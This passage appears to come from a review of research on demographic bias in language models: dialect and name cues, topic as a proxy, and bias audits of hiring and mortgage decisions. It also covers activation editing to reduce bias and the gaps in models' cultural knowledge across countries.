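Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, looked for differences in the answers themselves. They used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,396 people, who also reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other details. They placed each conversation before a new question, as if the same user had gone on to ask it, and gave both to versions of Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion). The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries, and none of the correct answers depended on who was asking.

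They called a model "sensitive" to a group on a question if its answers to that group differed significantly from its answers to a reference group, such as White or male users. The threshold for significance was $p < 0.05$, so chance alone would make a model appear sensitive on about one question in twenty. In some applications, both models were sensitive to whether the user was Black or White, or female or male, on more than half the questions.

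The differences did not consistently favour one group. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users but were more likely to advise most non-White groups to seek medical care. They were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits. On political facts, they gave more liberal answers to women than to men, and more conservative answers to Black users than to White users.

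A model could be "sensitive" on half the questions without giving different answers to half of them. For yes-or-no questions, Kearney and colleagues measured the probability that the model assigned to "yes", so a consistent shift from 52% to 55% could count even if most users saw the same reply. For medicine and law, they also selected the questions on which each model was most uncertain, where a small influence is most likely to show. The largest average difference in salary was just over $400.

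The experiment also does not show that the way people talk caused the differences. The participants wrote about different subjects, and some may have stated their identity outright. The researchers controlled for whether a conversation was unguided, about values or about something controversial, but not for its topic. The models could have been reacting to dialect, subject matter, a stated identity or something else.

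### Different cues to the same group

If a model infers that a user is Black and adjusts its answers accordingly, any cue that reveals the user's race should have much the same effect. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this on LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2, using 14.8 million prompts asking for health, legal and salary advice. They signalled race through a first name, African American English, an earlier conversation or a direct statement. For each question, they measured how far each cue shifted the answer from the one the model gave without a cue, and checked whether different cues shifted the answers to the same questions in the same way.

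The type of cue mattered more than the group. Much of a name's effect on the answers, for example, was the same whichever race the name suggested. Within a single type of cue, the shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. For a single group, the shifts under two different types of cue had a correlation of only about 0.66. Dialect was the most distinct cue, and its average correlation with the others was 0.49.

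A model can treat groups unequally even when the correlation is 0.98. If it took $1,000 off every salary it recommended to Black users and otherwise treated everyone alike, the correlation would be perfect. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared average outcomes. These were usually close to equal when the cue was a name or a conversation, but often not when it was dialect or a direct statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, one cue produced significantly higher outcomes for Black users than for White users while another produced lower ones. In 32.4% of cases, an auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial difference.

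OLMo2 provides the clearest evidence that a model can react to words without inferring a group. It never identified writers of African American English as Black, but the dialect changed its answers more than the other two models' answers. Compared with the same questions in standard English, outcomes were 4% higher in health, 8% higher in one other task and 8% lower in the third. Rewriting a question in a dialect changes its grammar, vocabulary and reading level, and a model can respond directly to any of these. Such responses can still be unfair to people who write in that dialect.

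Other results suggest that inference sometimes matters. Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to name each user's race, and in seven of the nine combinations this guess predicted the advice, usually better than the race the researchers had meant to signal. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries about $1,239 higher when it guessed that the user was Black rather than White, while the intended race made a difference of only $238. However, whatever led the model to guess "Black" could also have affected the salary directly.

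In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six cues across seven models and 10.5 million responses, and found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues. This is compatible with the finding of Tonneau and colleagues, who correlated the shifts in answers rather than the answers themselves. Under almost any cue, a model will tell someone with severe chest pain to see a doctor and someone with a mild headache not to, so raw answers will match closely even if each cue shifts them in a different direction.

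Weeber and colleagues also counted how many of 24 combinations of task and attribute (age, gender or ethnicity) showed significant differences between groups with each cue. Names in the system prompt led to such differences in one combination, conversations written by real people in nine, and users' explicit statements of their identity in 20. Explicit statements also led to larger differences. The model recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for some older users than for younger ones, more than ten times the largest average difference that Kearney and colleagues found.

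Weeber and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that a model treats a stated age or gender as a request to take it into account. A test that states the user's identity may therefore greatly overestimate the effect in ordinary conversations. The count of nine for real conversations is also uncertain. The researchers used only five conversations per group and treated the many answers that followed each as separate observations, so a single unusual conversation could have produced a significant result.

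Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found a similar contrast between dialect and stated identity. In Gemma-3-12B, describing the user as Black instead of White raised the refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points. When the researchers used dialect instead, the difference was only 0.6 points. They attribute this to safety training that reacts to explicit identity words. But nearly 98% of the "refusals" were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and only 38 responses cited a policy or declined outright. The other model they tested, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused. The dialect was synthetic and appeared only in the instruction, so the result may not apply to people who write in it naturally.

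### Inferring a group from a name or a conversation

Models can be good at inferring ethnicity from names. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) gave six models the names and counties of American voters who had reported their own race. The samples contained equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash was right for 83.8% of 10,000 voters in Florida, compared with 68.2% for the usual statistical method, which combines surnames with local census figures. On a smaller sample of 300, Gemini was right for 84.7% and the statistical method for 79.8%. GPT-4.1-mini was right for only 70.5% of the larger sample and identified fewer than half of the Black voters.

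The models Tonneau and colleagues tested did far worse with most of the cues a chatbot might receive. The table shows how often each model identified the user as Black when the prompt contained a cue for a Black user.

| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 8B | OLMo2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| African American English | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | Almost 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
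| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The figures for names are not directly comparable with Dasanaike's. Dasanaike supplied full names and counties and made the models choose a group, whereas Tonneau and colleagues supplied only first names and allowed the answer "unknown". When given no cue, GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown", while the other two models nearly always answered "White". A low figure in the table may therefore reflect a model's tendency to answer "unknown" or "White" by default, as well as a lack of information.

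Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, removed the option of not answering and had Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, choose a group for the user in each PRISM conversation on seven attributes. It scored 68.4 out of 100 on ethnicity, but always naming the most common group would have scored 73.2. It beat that baseline only on gender and English proficiency. Probes on two smaller models generally did better than chance, but their best scores were only about 70 out of 100 when choosing between two equally common groups.

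These results are much weaker than the 94% to 98% that Chen and colleagues reported, probably because real people do not write to display a trait. They also make it unlikely that accurate inference explains most of the differences Kearney and colleagues found, since both teams used the same conversations. Kimi still beat random guessing on six of the seven attributes, so the conversations do contain some information about these traits, and a chatbot that remembers months of conversations would have far more evidence than a single one provides.

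### Significance and size

Neplenbroek and colleagues also repeated the main experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B, this time recording the answers the models actually gave. They again found many significant but small differences between groups. Where salaries differed significantly, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. For yes-or-no questions, the largest gap was 4.92 percentage points, or about 2.5 questions in 50. By contrast, recommended salaries could differ by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

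Statistical significance indicates that a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that it is large. With $n$ people in each of two groups, the smallest gap in average salary that would count as significant is roughly

$$1.96 \times s \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the recommendations vary from person to person. In PRISM, the salaries that Gemma recommended to two users differed by about $1,680 on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about $1,500 if they follow a bell curve. With 100 people in each group, a gap would need to be about $416 to count as significant. With 700 in each, $157 would be enough.

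Under the same assumptions, if two groups' averages differed by $571, a randomly chosen person from the favoured group would receive a higher recommendation than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A user's group would therefore be a weak predictor of the advice that person received.

Small gaps can still do harm when many people use a system. If a million people from each of two groups asked about benefits, a gap of 4.92 percentage points would mean that about 49,000 more people in one group would hear that they qualified. The direction of a gap may also differ between models. Kearney and colleagues found that older users received lower salary recommendations, while Neplenbroek and colleagues report slightly lower ones for younger users.

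The much larger differences between individual conversations are a fault regardless of which groups the users belong to. The salary questions already specified the job, location, education and experience, so an earlier chat about holidays should not have changed the answer.

### Whether topic is a proxy

To find out what drove these differences, Neplenbroek and colleagues fitted statistical models that predicted the advice from the user's group and many features of the conversation, including its topic, emotional tone, politeness and readability. Topic was generally the strongest predictor. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommended salaries, while those about tight budgets or looking for work led to lower ones. Some effects had no obvious explanation. For example, people who had discussed pets were more likely to be advised to see a doctor.

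The strongest evidence comes from the Community Alignment Dataset, a second collection of conversations with participants in India and the United States. One statistical model accounted for 77.5% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations after these conversations. Most participants received their opening prompt at random, much as in an experiment, so the prompts themselves probably caused the differences in recommendations. However, the researchers treated each opening prompt as a topic, so this result reflects exact wording as well as subject matter.

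In PRISM, people chose their own topics, and their choices differed by group. Younger users were more likely to discuss looking for work, and women and non-binary users were more likely to discuss gender and LGBTQ+ identity. If a model treats everyone who discusses a given topic alike, the average gap between groups $A$ and $B$ is

$$\text{gap} = \sum_t \big(p_A(t) - p_B(t)\big)\,y(t),$$

where $p_A(t)$ and $p_B(t)$ are the shares of each group's conversations that are about topic $t$, and $y(t)$ is the average answer after that topic. Suppose that discussing a job search lowers the recommended salary by $2,000 compared with any other topic, and that 10% of younger users and 4% of older users discuss one. Younger users would then receive $120 less on average. A topic can therefore have a large effect on individuals but produce only a small gap between groups.

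Topic is arguably a proxy because it has both proxy capacity and proxy use. It is irrelevant to the questions, and it affects groups unevenly. The people affected are also unlikely to notice, because they see only their own answers.

The argument against calling topic a proxy is that it reveals very little about who someone is, since many older people also look for work. There is also no sign that a job search lowers the recommended salary by suggesting that the user is young, so topic would not meet Prince and Schwarcz's stricter definition of a proxy.

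Much of the gap also remains unexplained in Neplenbroek and colleagues' own analysis. Adding topic to their statistical models reduced the influence of the user's group by an average of only 14.42% across settings. This probably understates the role of topic, for two reasons. The average seems to include the Community Alignment Dataset, where random assignment largely prevents topic from standing in for a group. In PRISM, the researchers had only 22 broad topics, which covered 70% of the conversations, so they could not account for finer differences in subject.

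They also compared pairs of PRISM users directly. The table shows the average difference between the salaries Gemma recommended to the two people in each pair.

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Two people from the same group who discussed the same broad topic received recommendations that differed by almost $1,500 on average. A difference in topic added about $180 to that gap, and a difference in group added no more than $14, so something else in the conversations affected the recommendations much more than either topic or group.

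Topic can therefore reasonably be called a weak proxy in the broad sense, because some differences between groups affect the advice through it. This effect is not evidence that the models identify users' groups and treat them accordingly. On political questions, some of it may instead come from a model's tendency to agree with views the user has already expressed.

The remedy depends on the cause. Neplenbroek and colleagues told the models not to base their advice on any of the user's characteristics, and this helped only with political questions. One would expect this if the models were mostly reacting to the conversation rather than to an inferred identity. Asking the question in a new conversation would remove the influence of the earlier one, unless the chatbot has a memory feature that carries it over.

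## Proxies in decisions about applicants and borrowers

An applicant for a job or a mortgage may never learn that the employer or lender consulted a language model, and so is in a weaker position than someone who asks a chatbot for advice and can ignore the answer. Researchers study such decisions mainly with paired-input tests, which compare a model's outputs for applications that differ in a single feature.

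### Judging people by their dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and rate each speaker's character, but used tweets instead of recordings. One set contained 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English, and another contained unrelated tweets in both dialects. They put each tweet into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "a person who says [the tweet] tends to be", and measured the probability that a model gave to words such as "intelligent" or "lazy" coming next.

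The 12 models ranged from versions of GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4. They matched writers of African American English to less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and writers of standard English to jobs such as professor or economist. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the prompt said the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 22.8% of those who wrote in standard English.

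When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked directly about African Americans, the adjectives they most strongly associated with the group were all favourable, such as "brilliant", but those they most strongly associated with the dialect were all unfavourable. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out open racism because they recognise it, but do nothing to teach models to treat the two dialects alike. Consistent with this, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, described African Americans more favourably than GPT-3 did, but its associations with the dialect were not significantly different.

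The experiment does not establish that the models inferred anyone's race. Further tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard English could not explain the results. But a model could learn negative associations with this particular dialect from training text that parodies it, without connecting the dialect to race. OLMo2, for instance, changed its advice to writers of African American English without ever identifying them as Black. The models tested are also old, and real courts do not decide cases from a single tweet. The experiment still shows that a model can describe a group favourably while penalising the way its members write. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) extends the method to tweets that a model reads side by side.

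### Interview gaps that appear with realistic details

Several hiring tests have found a bias in favor of Black applicants, although these results might suggest that newer models have a hidden bias against them. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took just over 100 real information technology résumés and gave each one names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman. They asked seven models whether to interview each candidate, always adding one of four instructions against bias. In this simple test, the average racial gap in interview rates was at most about 2 percentage points for each model.

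They then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the average gap rose to between 6.6 and 8.9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and to 11.6 points for the open-weight model Mistral Small 24B. With some individual instructions, the gap reached almost 15 points. Every sizeable gap favoured Black over White candidates or women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller. Details about General Motors and Palantir had similar effects. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

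Asking the three commercial models to explain their reasoning briefly before each decision shrank the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. For this test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Part of the explanation may be that the models became stricter. A slight preference changes the outcome only for candidates close to the cut-off. If a model's scores follow a bell curve, the gap in interview rates is roughly

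$$\text{gap} \approx \delta \times \varphi(c),$$

where $\delta$ is the bonus that one group receives, in standard deviations, and $\varphi(c)$ is the height of the curve at the cut-off $c$. A bonus of 0.2 produces a gap of about 2 points when the model accepts 95% of candidates, and nearly 8 points when it accepts 40%. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple test and 40% with Meta's details. By this formula, the stricter cut-off alone would have raised its gap from 1.9 points to about 3.5, far short of 11.6, so the details seem to have strengthened the preference as well. An audit in which nearly everyone passes is still a poor guide to how a model will treat applicants when an employer can interview only a few.

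Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added a line listing membership in a college's alumni technology network. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, to indicate Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory to indicate White ones. All four open-weight models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, by an average of 2.3 to 7.6 points.

### Editing the model's internal activity

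Because instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the bias from inside the open-weight models. A model processes text in a series of stages called layers. Each layer represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called an activation.

They first ran each model on artificial decision scenarios from a 2023 study by Alex Tamkin and colleagues, in which names and other details signalled race and gender. At each layer, they averaged the activations for one group to get $r_+$ and for the other to get $r_-$. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by its usual variation, and scaled the result to a length of one. This gave a direction $u$ that separates the two groups. The neutral point $b$ lies halfway between the groups' average positions along it:

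$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle r_+,u\rangle + \langle r_-,u\rangle\big),$$

where $\langle r,u\rangle$ is the position of $r$ along the direction $u$. When the model reads a résumé, the edit replaces each activation $v$ with

$$v' = v - \big(\langle v,u\rangle - b\big)\,u.$$

Suppose the averages for White and Black names lie at 3 and 1 along the direction, so the neutral point is 2. Activations at 1.2 and 3.5 would both move to 2, and everything at right angles to the direction would stay the same. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender at every layer and every word. They had first tried setting the position to zero, but this badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

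The table shows the results with Meta's details, averaged over the four instructions. Positive gaps favour Black candidates.

| Model | Racial gap, simple test | Racial gap with details | Racial gap after edit | Candidates accepted, before and after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 53.5%, 67.0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 83.1%, 86.7% |
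| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 79.6%, 79.3% |

The edit nearly closed the average racial gaps, although larger gaps remained with some instructions. It reduced general ability only slightly in most of the models. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three of them and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B.

The edit changed more than the racial preference. With one instruction, Gemma-3 12B accepted 43% of White candidates and 56% of Black candidates before the edit, and 72% and 73% after it. Removing only the preference should bring the two rates together near their old values, so the edit must have made the model more lenient in general. An employer using the edited model would need to check which candidates now pass, as well as whether the groups pass equally often.

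Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with a similar approach in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They searched two small models for a "race subspace", a set of many directions that together represent an applicant's race. Averaging the activations within this subspace across applicants cut the bias of Gemma 2B by 37% to 57%, but changing the format of the prompt could make the method fail. The two teams used different models and different ways of finding the directions, so it is unclear why only one method worked well on new prompts. Both methods require access to a model's activations, which an employer using a commercial chatbot does not have.

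### Mortgage decisions and the reasons given for them

In lending, neighbourhood is the best-known proxy for race. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used 8,373 real mortgage applications that American lenders had denied, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They gave each application to a model twice, once in its original form and once with the area's minority share and relative income replaced by those of a mostly White area with similar incomes in the same metropolitan region. The applicant's income, debts, loan amount and loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the home's value) stayed the same.

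Four small open-weight models decided whether to approve each version. The table shows how many percentage points more often they denied the minority-area version, averaged over 15 combinations of state and group.

| Added instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Be fair and follow lending law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
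| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as a fair-lending examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic areas in New York. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications there and 34.0% of the versions set in White areas. No instruction reduced the gap for all four models, and telling the model to act as an examiner widened it for three of them.

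Agarwal and colleagues also had the models choose from nine standard reasons for each denial. When a model denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-area version. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often, even though the loan-to-value ratio was identical. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history more often, although the prompt contained no credit information. Mistral-7B, which showed almost no gap in its decisions, gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the denials for Hispanic areas in New York and 7.7% of those for the matched White areas. The real lender had not given most of the extra reasons.

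A rejected borrower needs these reasons to know what to fix or dispute, and "other" doesn't help with either. Instructions against bias made this worse. When told to be fair and follow the law, Qwen2.5-7B cited "other" more often and most specific reasons less often for minority areas.

The prompt stated the minority share as a percentage, so the audit shows that these models use a neighbourhood's racial make-up when they are given it, but not that they would infer it from an address. The prompt also left out credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. Incomes in the matched areas could differ slightly, which might explain a little of the gap. The researchers did not use the chat format that three of the models were trained on, so the instructions might work better in normal use. Lenders would also be more likely to use larger models.

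### Why the direction of bias differs between studies

The dialect and mortgage experiments found a penalty for minority groups, while Karvonen and Marks found a preference for them. One explanation is that developers have changed how they tune their models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in having a typically Black or White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose applicants with White names for a phone interview 2.12 points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and seven favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women.

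Gao and colleagues suggest that later tuning first reversed the older bias and then began to remove it. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare any model before and after tuning. Some later models are also exceptions. Gemma 2B, released in 2024, accepted White applicants about 15 points more often than Black ones in Nguyen and Tan's hypothetical university admissions.

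A model's age also cannot explain why a single model favours different groups in different tests. Llama-3.1-8B had the strongest preference for Black names in Gao and colleagues' study and the largest penalty for minority areas in the mortgage audit. GPT-4o-mini chose women for phone interviews 1.85 points more often than men. But in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), its salary estimates from matched résumés averaged $899 higher for men.

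Some of these differences come from the cues used. Keita and colleagues varied names, titles, pronouns and descriptions, such as "people manager" for women and "technical lead" for men. All five models gave men higher average salaries, by about 1% to 3%. In a smaller test that separated the cues, the name, title and pronouns explained between a third and three fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect, and the descriptions explained the rest. A study that changed only names would have found a smaller gap, or none. The differences by race were less consistent.

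Race and gender can also interact. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarises an audit of over 360,000 résumés in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. Averaging the scores of men and women could therefore hide a racial gap. The paper also cites a study of models that search for suitable résumés instead of answering questions. These models favoured White names in 85% of comparisons.

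Changing the task can reverse the direction of a model's bias even when the cue stays the same. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) gave a version of Mistral only the credit score and race of loan applicants. At low credit scores, the model quoted Black applicants higher interest rates than White applicants but was also more inclined to approve their loans. Anyone who checked only approvals would have concluded that the model favoured Black applicants.

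The direction of a model's bias can also depend on the rest of the prompt. When the prompt gave only a credit score and race, Command R quoted Black applicants rates that were on average 97 basis points (0.97 percentage points) lower than those for White applicants. When the prompt also included income, debts and the size of the loan, the rates for Black applicants were 23 basis points higher. Mistral's answers also depended on the race that the prompt gave the loan officer. Its rates for Black applicants were 37 basis points lower than for White applicants when the officer was Black, and 31 basis points higher when the officer was White. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) likewise suggests that the framing of the task and gendered wording in job advertisements may determine which sex a model favours.

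There is therefore no general answer to whether language models favour one group. A preference for Black applicants and a penalty against them are both unequal treatment, and employers and lenders can find out which one a system has only by testing it on their own task with their own prompts.

### What a college or neighbourhood signals besides race

A gap in how a model treats Howard and Georgetown graduates may not reflect race, because colleges also differ in prestige, location and the subjects they are known for. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge this and reduced the problem by pairing colleges of broadly similar standing in the same city. Cook and Kazinnik's college test is more vulnerable to it. They compared Howard with Brigham Young University, where about 99% of students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so any gap could reflect religion as easily as race.

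Karvonen and Marks's main reply is that the internal edit removed most of the college gap, even though the edit's race direction came from separate scenarios that had nothing to do with these colleges. Mistral favoured Howard and Morehouse by an average of 7.6 points before the edit and favoured the other colleges by 1.0 point after it. If the models had been responding only to prestige or location, neutralising race should have made little difference.

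This is good evidence that race played a part, but it does not fully isolate race. Names also correlate with education and income, so a direction based partly on names may capture some of those differences. The edit also changed overall acceptance rates, and in Gemma-3 12B it turned a 7.6-point preference for Howard and Morehouse into a 2.1-point preference for the other two. A stronger test would be to edit each model along an unrelated direction and along one for prestige, then check whether the college gap survived. Cook and Kazinnik report that college and explicit race cues were active in the same layers of their models. This is weaker evidence because one layer can represent many things.

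Another approach is to separate the routes by which race or gender can affect a score. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, built 60,884 artificial résumés from American population statistics, so that education, experience, names and home states varied together much as they do in reality. They then divided each gap into three parts:

$$\text{total gap} = \text{direct effect} + \text{effect through qualifications} + \text{effect through proxies}.$$

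The qualifications were education and years of experience, and the proxies were names and home states. In 6 of 120 tests, the total effect was close to zero only because the direct and indirect effects cancelled out, so simply comparing average scores would have missed both.

The division helps an employer tell a gap due to experience from one due to names, but it does not show why a name or address affects the model's output. Yu and colleagues count the home state as a proxy by definition, although a model might mark down a distant applicant for living too far away. They also found "direct" effects in 49 of 80 tests where the résumés did not state race or gender. They take this to mean that the models inferred race or gender from other details. But a model can respond only to what is in the résumé, so these effects must have come through some detail that the analysis did not fully capture.

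The mortgage audit included no internal edit that could help separate the explanations for the neighbourhood results. A model might have learned from its training text that homes in minority areas sell for less, and treated the minority share as a sign of risk to the lender. That would still be proxy use, because the model would be using the area's racial make-up to judge the loan. The college case is less clear, because a model might have favoured Howard graduates only for the university's reputation. That would not be proxy discrimination in Prince and Schwarcz's sense, but the employer might still have to justify the preference's effect on other applicants under disparate impact law.

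## Population mismatch: whose text the model learned from and who uses it

A model can also serve a group badly without reacting to any sign that a user belongs to it. A chatbot trained on thousands of pages about American birthday parties and hardly any about Ethiopian ones will answer questions about Ethiopian parties badly, whatever the user's name or dialect. The cause is a population mismatch, meaning that the people who use the model differ from the people whose text it was trained on.

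Populations can differ in two ways, which machine-learning researchers call subpopulation shift and concept shift. In subpopulation shift, the mix of people changes while the right answers stay the same, as when a company tests a product mostly on native English speakers and then sells it where most users learned English at school. In concept shift, the same words call for a different answer. For example, someone who asks in Spanish for the motorway speed limit needs one answer in Spain and another in Mexico.

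### When the mix of people changes

Suppose a model gets 5% of requests from group A wrong and 20% of those from group B. If group A supplies 95% of the test cases, the overall error rate in the test is

$$0.95 \times 5\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 5.75\%.$$

If only 40% of the model's actual users belong to group A, the error rate in deployment is

$$0.40 \times 5\% + 0.60 \times 20\% = 14\%.$$

Both calculations use the same model. A tester who knows the mix of future users can do the second one before release by replacing each group's share of the test with its share of the users. Statisticians call this reweighting.

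Reweighting works only if each group's error rate is the same in deployment as in the test. Suppose the members of group B who took part in the test were students with good English, while most of the group's real users are older people whose English is weaker. If the model gets 35% of the group's requests wrong in deployment, the overall error rate would be 23%, not 14%. The tester also needs enough cases from each group. In a test of 1,000 requests, only 50 would come from group B, so if the measured error rate for the group is 20%, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 31%. The deployment forecast would then range from about 7% to 21%.

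An unrepresentative test can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. A rival model with error rates of 4% for group A and 30% for group B would have an overall error rate of 5.3% on the test, slightly lower than the original's, but 19.6% in deployment.

Even a perfect forecast doesn't change the model, so members of group B still get a wrong answer one time in five, compared with one in twenty for group A. Developers can also give group B more weight in training, which helps if the data contain what the model needs to learn. In Suresh and Guttag's example, adding records of women's heart attacks fixed the medical model because those records contained the information it needed.

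Model performance can differ greatly between populations. *EuraGovExam* (Kim, Gil and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on scanned questions from civil service exams in South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, India and the European Union. The variance in scores between places was 2.52 times the variance between subjects. Some models scored over 90% on Taiwanese and EU questions but under 30% on Japanese ones. The exams may differ in difficulty, but a Japanese ministry would still learn little from a model's average score.

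### When the right answer changes

Adding data is a poor remedy when the right answer depends on where the user lives. Suppose two countries share a language but have different rules for licensing electricians, and 95% of the training text on the subject comes from country A. A model that gives country A's rule to everyone will be wrong for every user in country B. Adding text from country B until it makes up most of the data would only move the errors to country A. The model needs to get the user's location or give both rules.

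A test won't reveal this problem if its answer key contains only country A's rules. The model will score 100%, and reweighting the results will still predict no errors in country B.

In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) separated questions of this kind from others. They collected over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from academic, professional and licensing exams in 86 countries. The table shows how often three commercial models answered correctly in the original language. Guessing would give 25%.

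| Type of question | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere, such as mathematics | 78.7% | 77.0% | 81.1% |
| Answer depends on the country, such as voting ages | 76.2% | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Widely documented fact about a place | 86.1% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| Fact found mainly in local sources | 72.5% | 67.0% | 75.2% |

The models did nearly as well on questions whose answer depends on the country as on those with the same answer everywhere, perhaps because a question's language often suggests the country. Translating the questions into English lowered Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 8.2 points on country-dependent questions but by only 1 point on the others. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed smaller differences in the same direction. Translation may have removed that clue, although translation errors could also have contributed. The categories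 are approximate, because GPT-5.5 assigned them and agreed with human annotators on only 76% of a sample.

### Everyday life in the United States and Ethiopia

The lowest scores in the table are for facts found mainly in local sources, as facts about everyday customs often are. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia.

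Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) produced these figures in *BLEnD*. They wrote 500 questions on subjects such as food, school and holidays, including what preschool children commonly eat as a snack, and adapted them to 16 countries and regions. At least five people from each place answered every question, and a model's answer counted as correct if it matched any of theirs. Each question named the place, so the models did not have to guess it.

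The two percentages are averages over 16 models of the time, and they compare questions about the United States in English with questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. They therefore combine a gap in cultural knowledge with a gap in language ability. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, separated these gaps by testing GPT-4.1 on Ethiopia in both languages. It scored 80.2% on the United States, 42.2% on Ethiopia in English and 35.4% on Ethiopia in Amharic. Switching from Amharic to English closed only about 7 points of the 45-point gap between the two countries.

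A shared language does not ensure similar results either. In the original study, GPT-4 scored 31.63 points higher on questions about South Korea than on questions about North Korea, although both sets were in Korean. The North Korean answers came from a very small pool of people, which makes that comparison less certain.

The format of a test can hide such gaps. GPT-4.1 scored 84.9% on multiple-choice questions about Morocco but only 43.4% when it wrote its own answers in English. The wrong options were answers from other countries, so a model could get a question right by picking the option that sounded Moroccan. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) found a similar contrast for the Igbo people of Nigeria. Most of the models it tested also did no better on open questions in English than in Igbo.

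Automatic scoring can also exaggerate the gaps. It looks for an exact match after simplifying word endings, so it misses correct answers more often in languages whose words take many forms. When one team had people check its system's Persian answers, their scores were 18 percentage points higher than the automatic ones. Scoring errors could explain some of the gap between Amharic and English, but not the gap between the United States and Ethiopia when both sets of questions are in English.

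### Why models learn rare material less well

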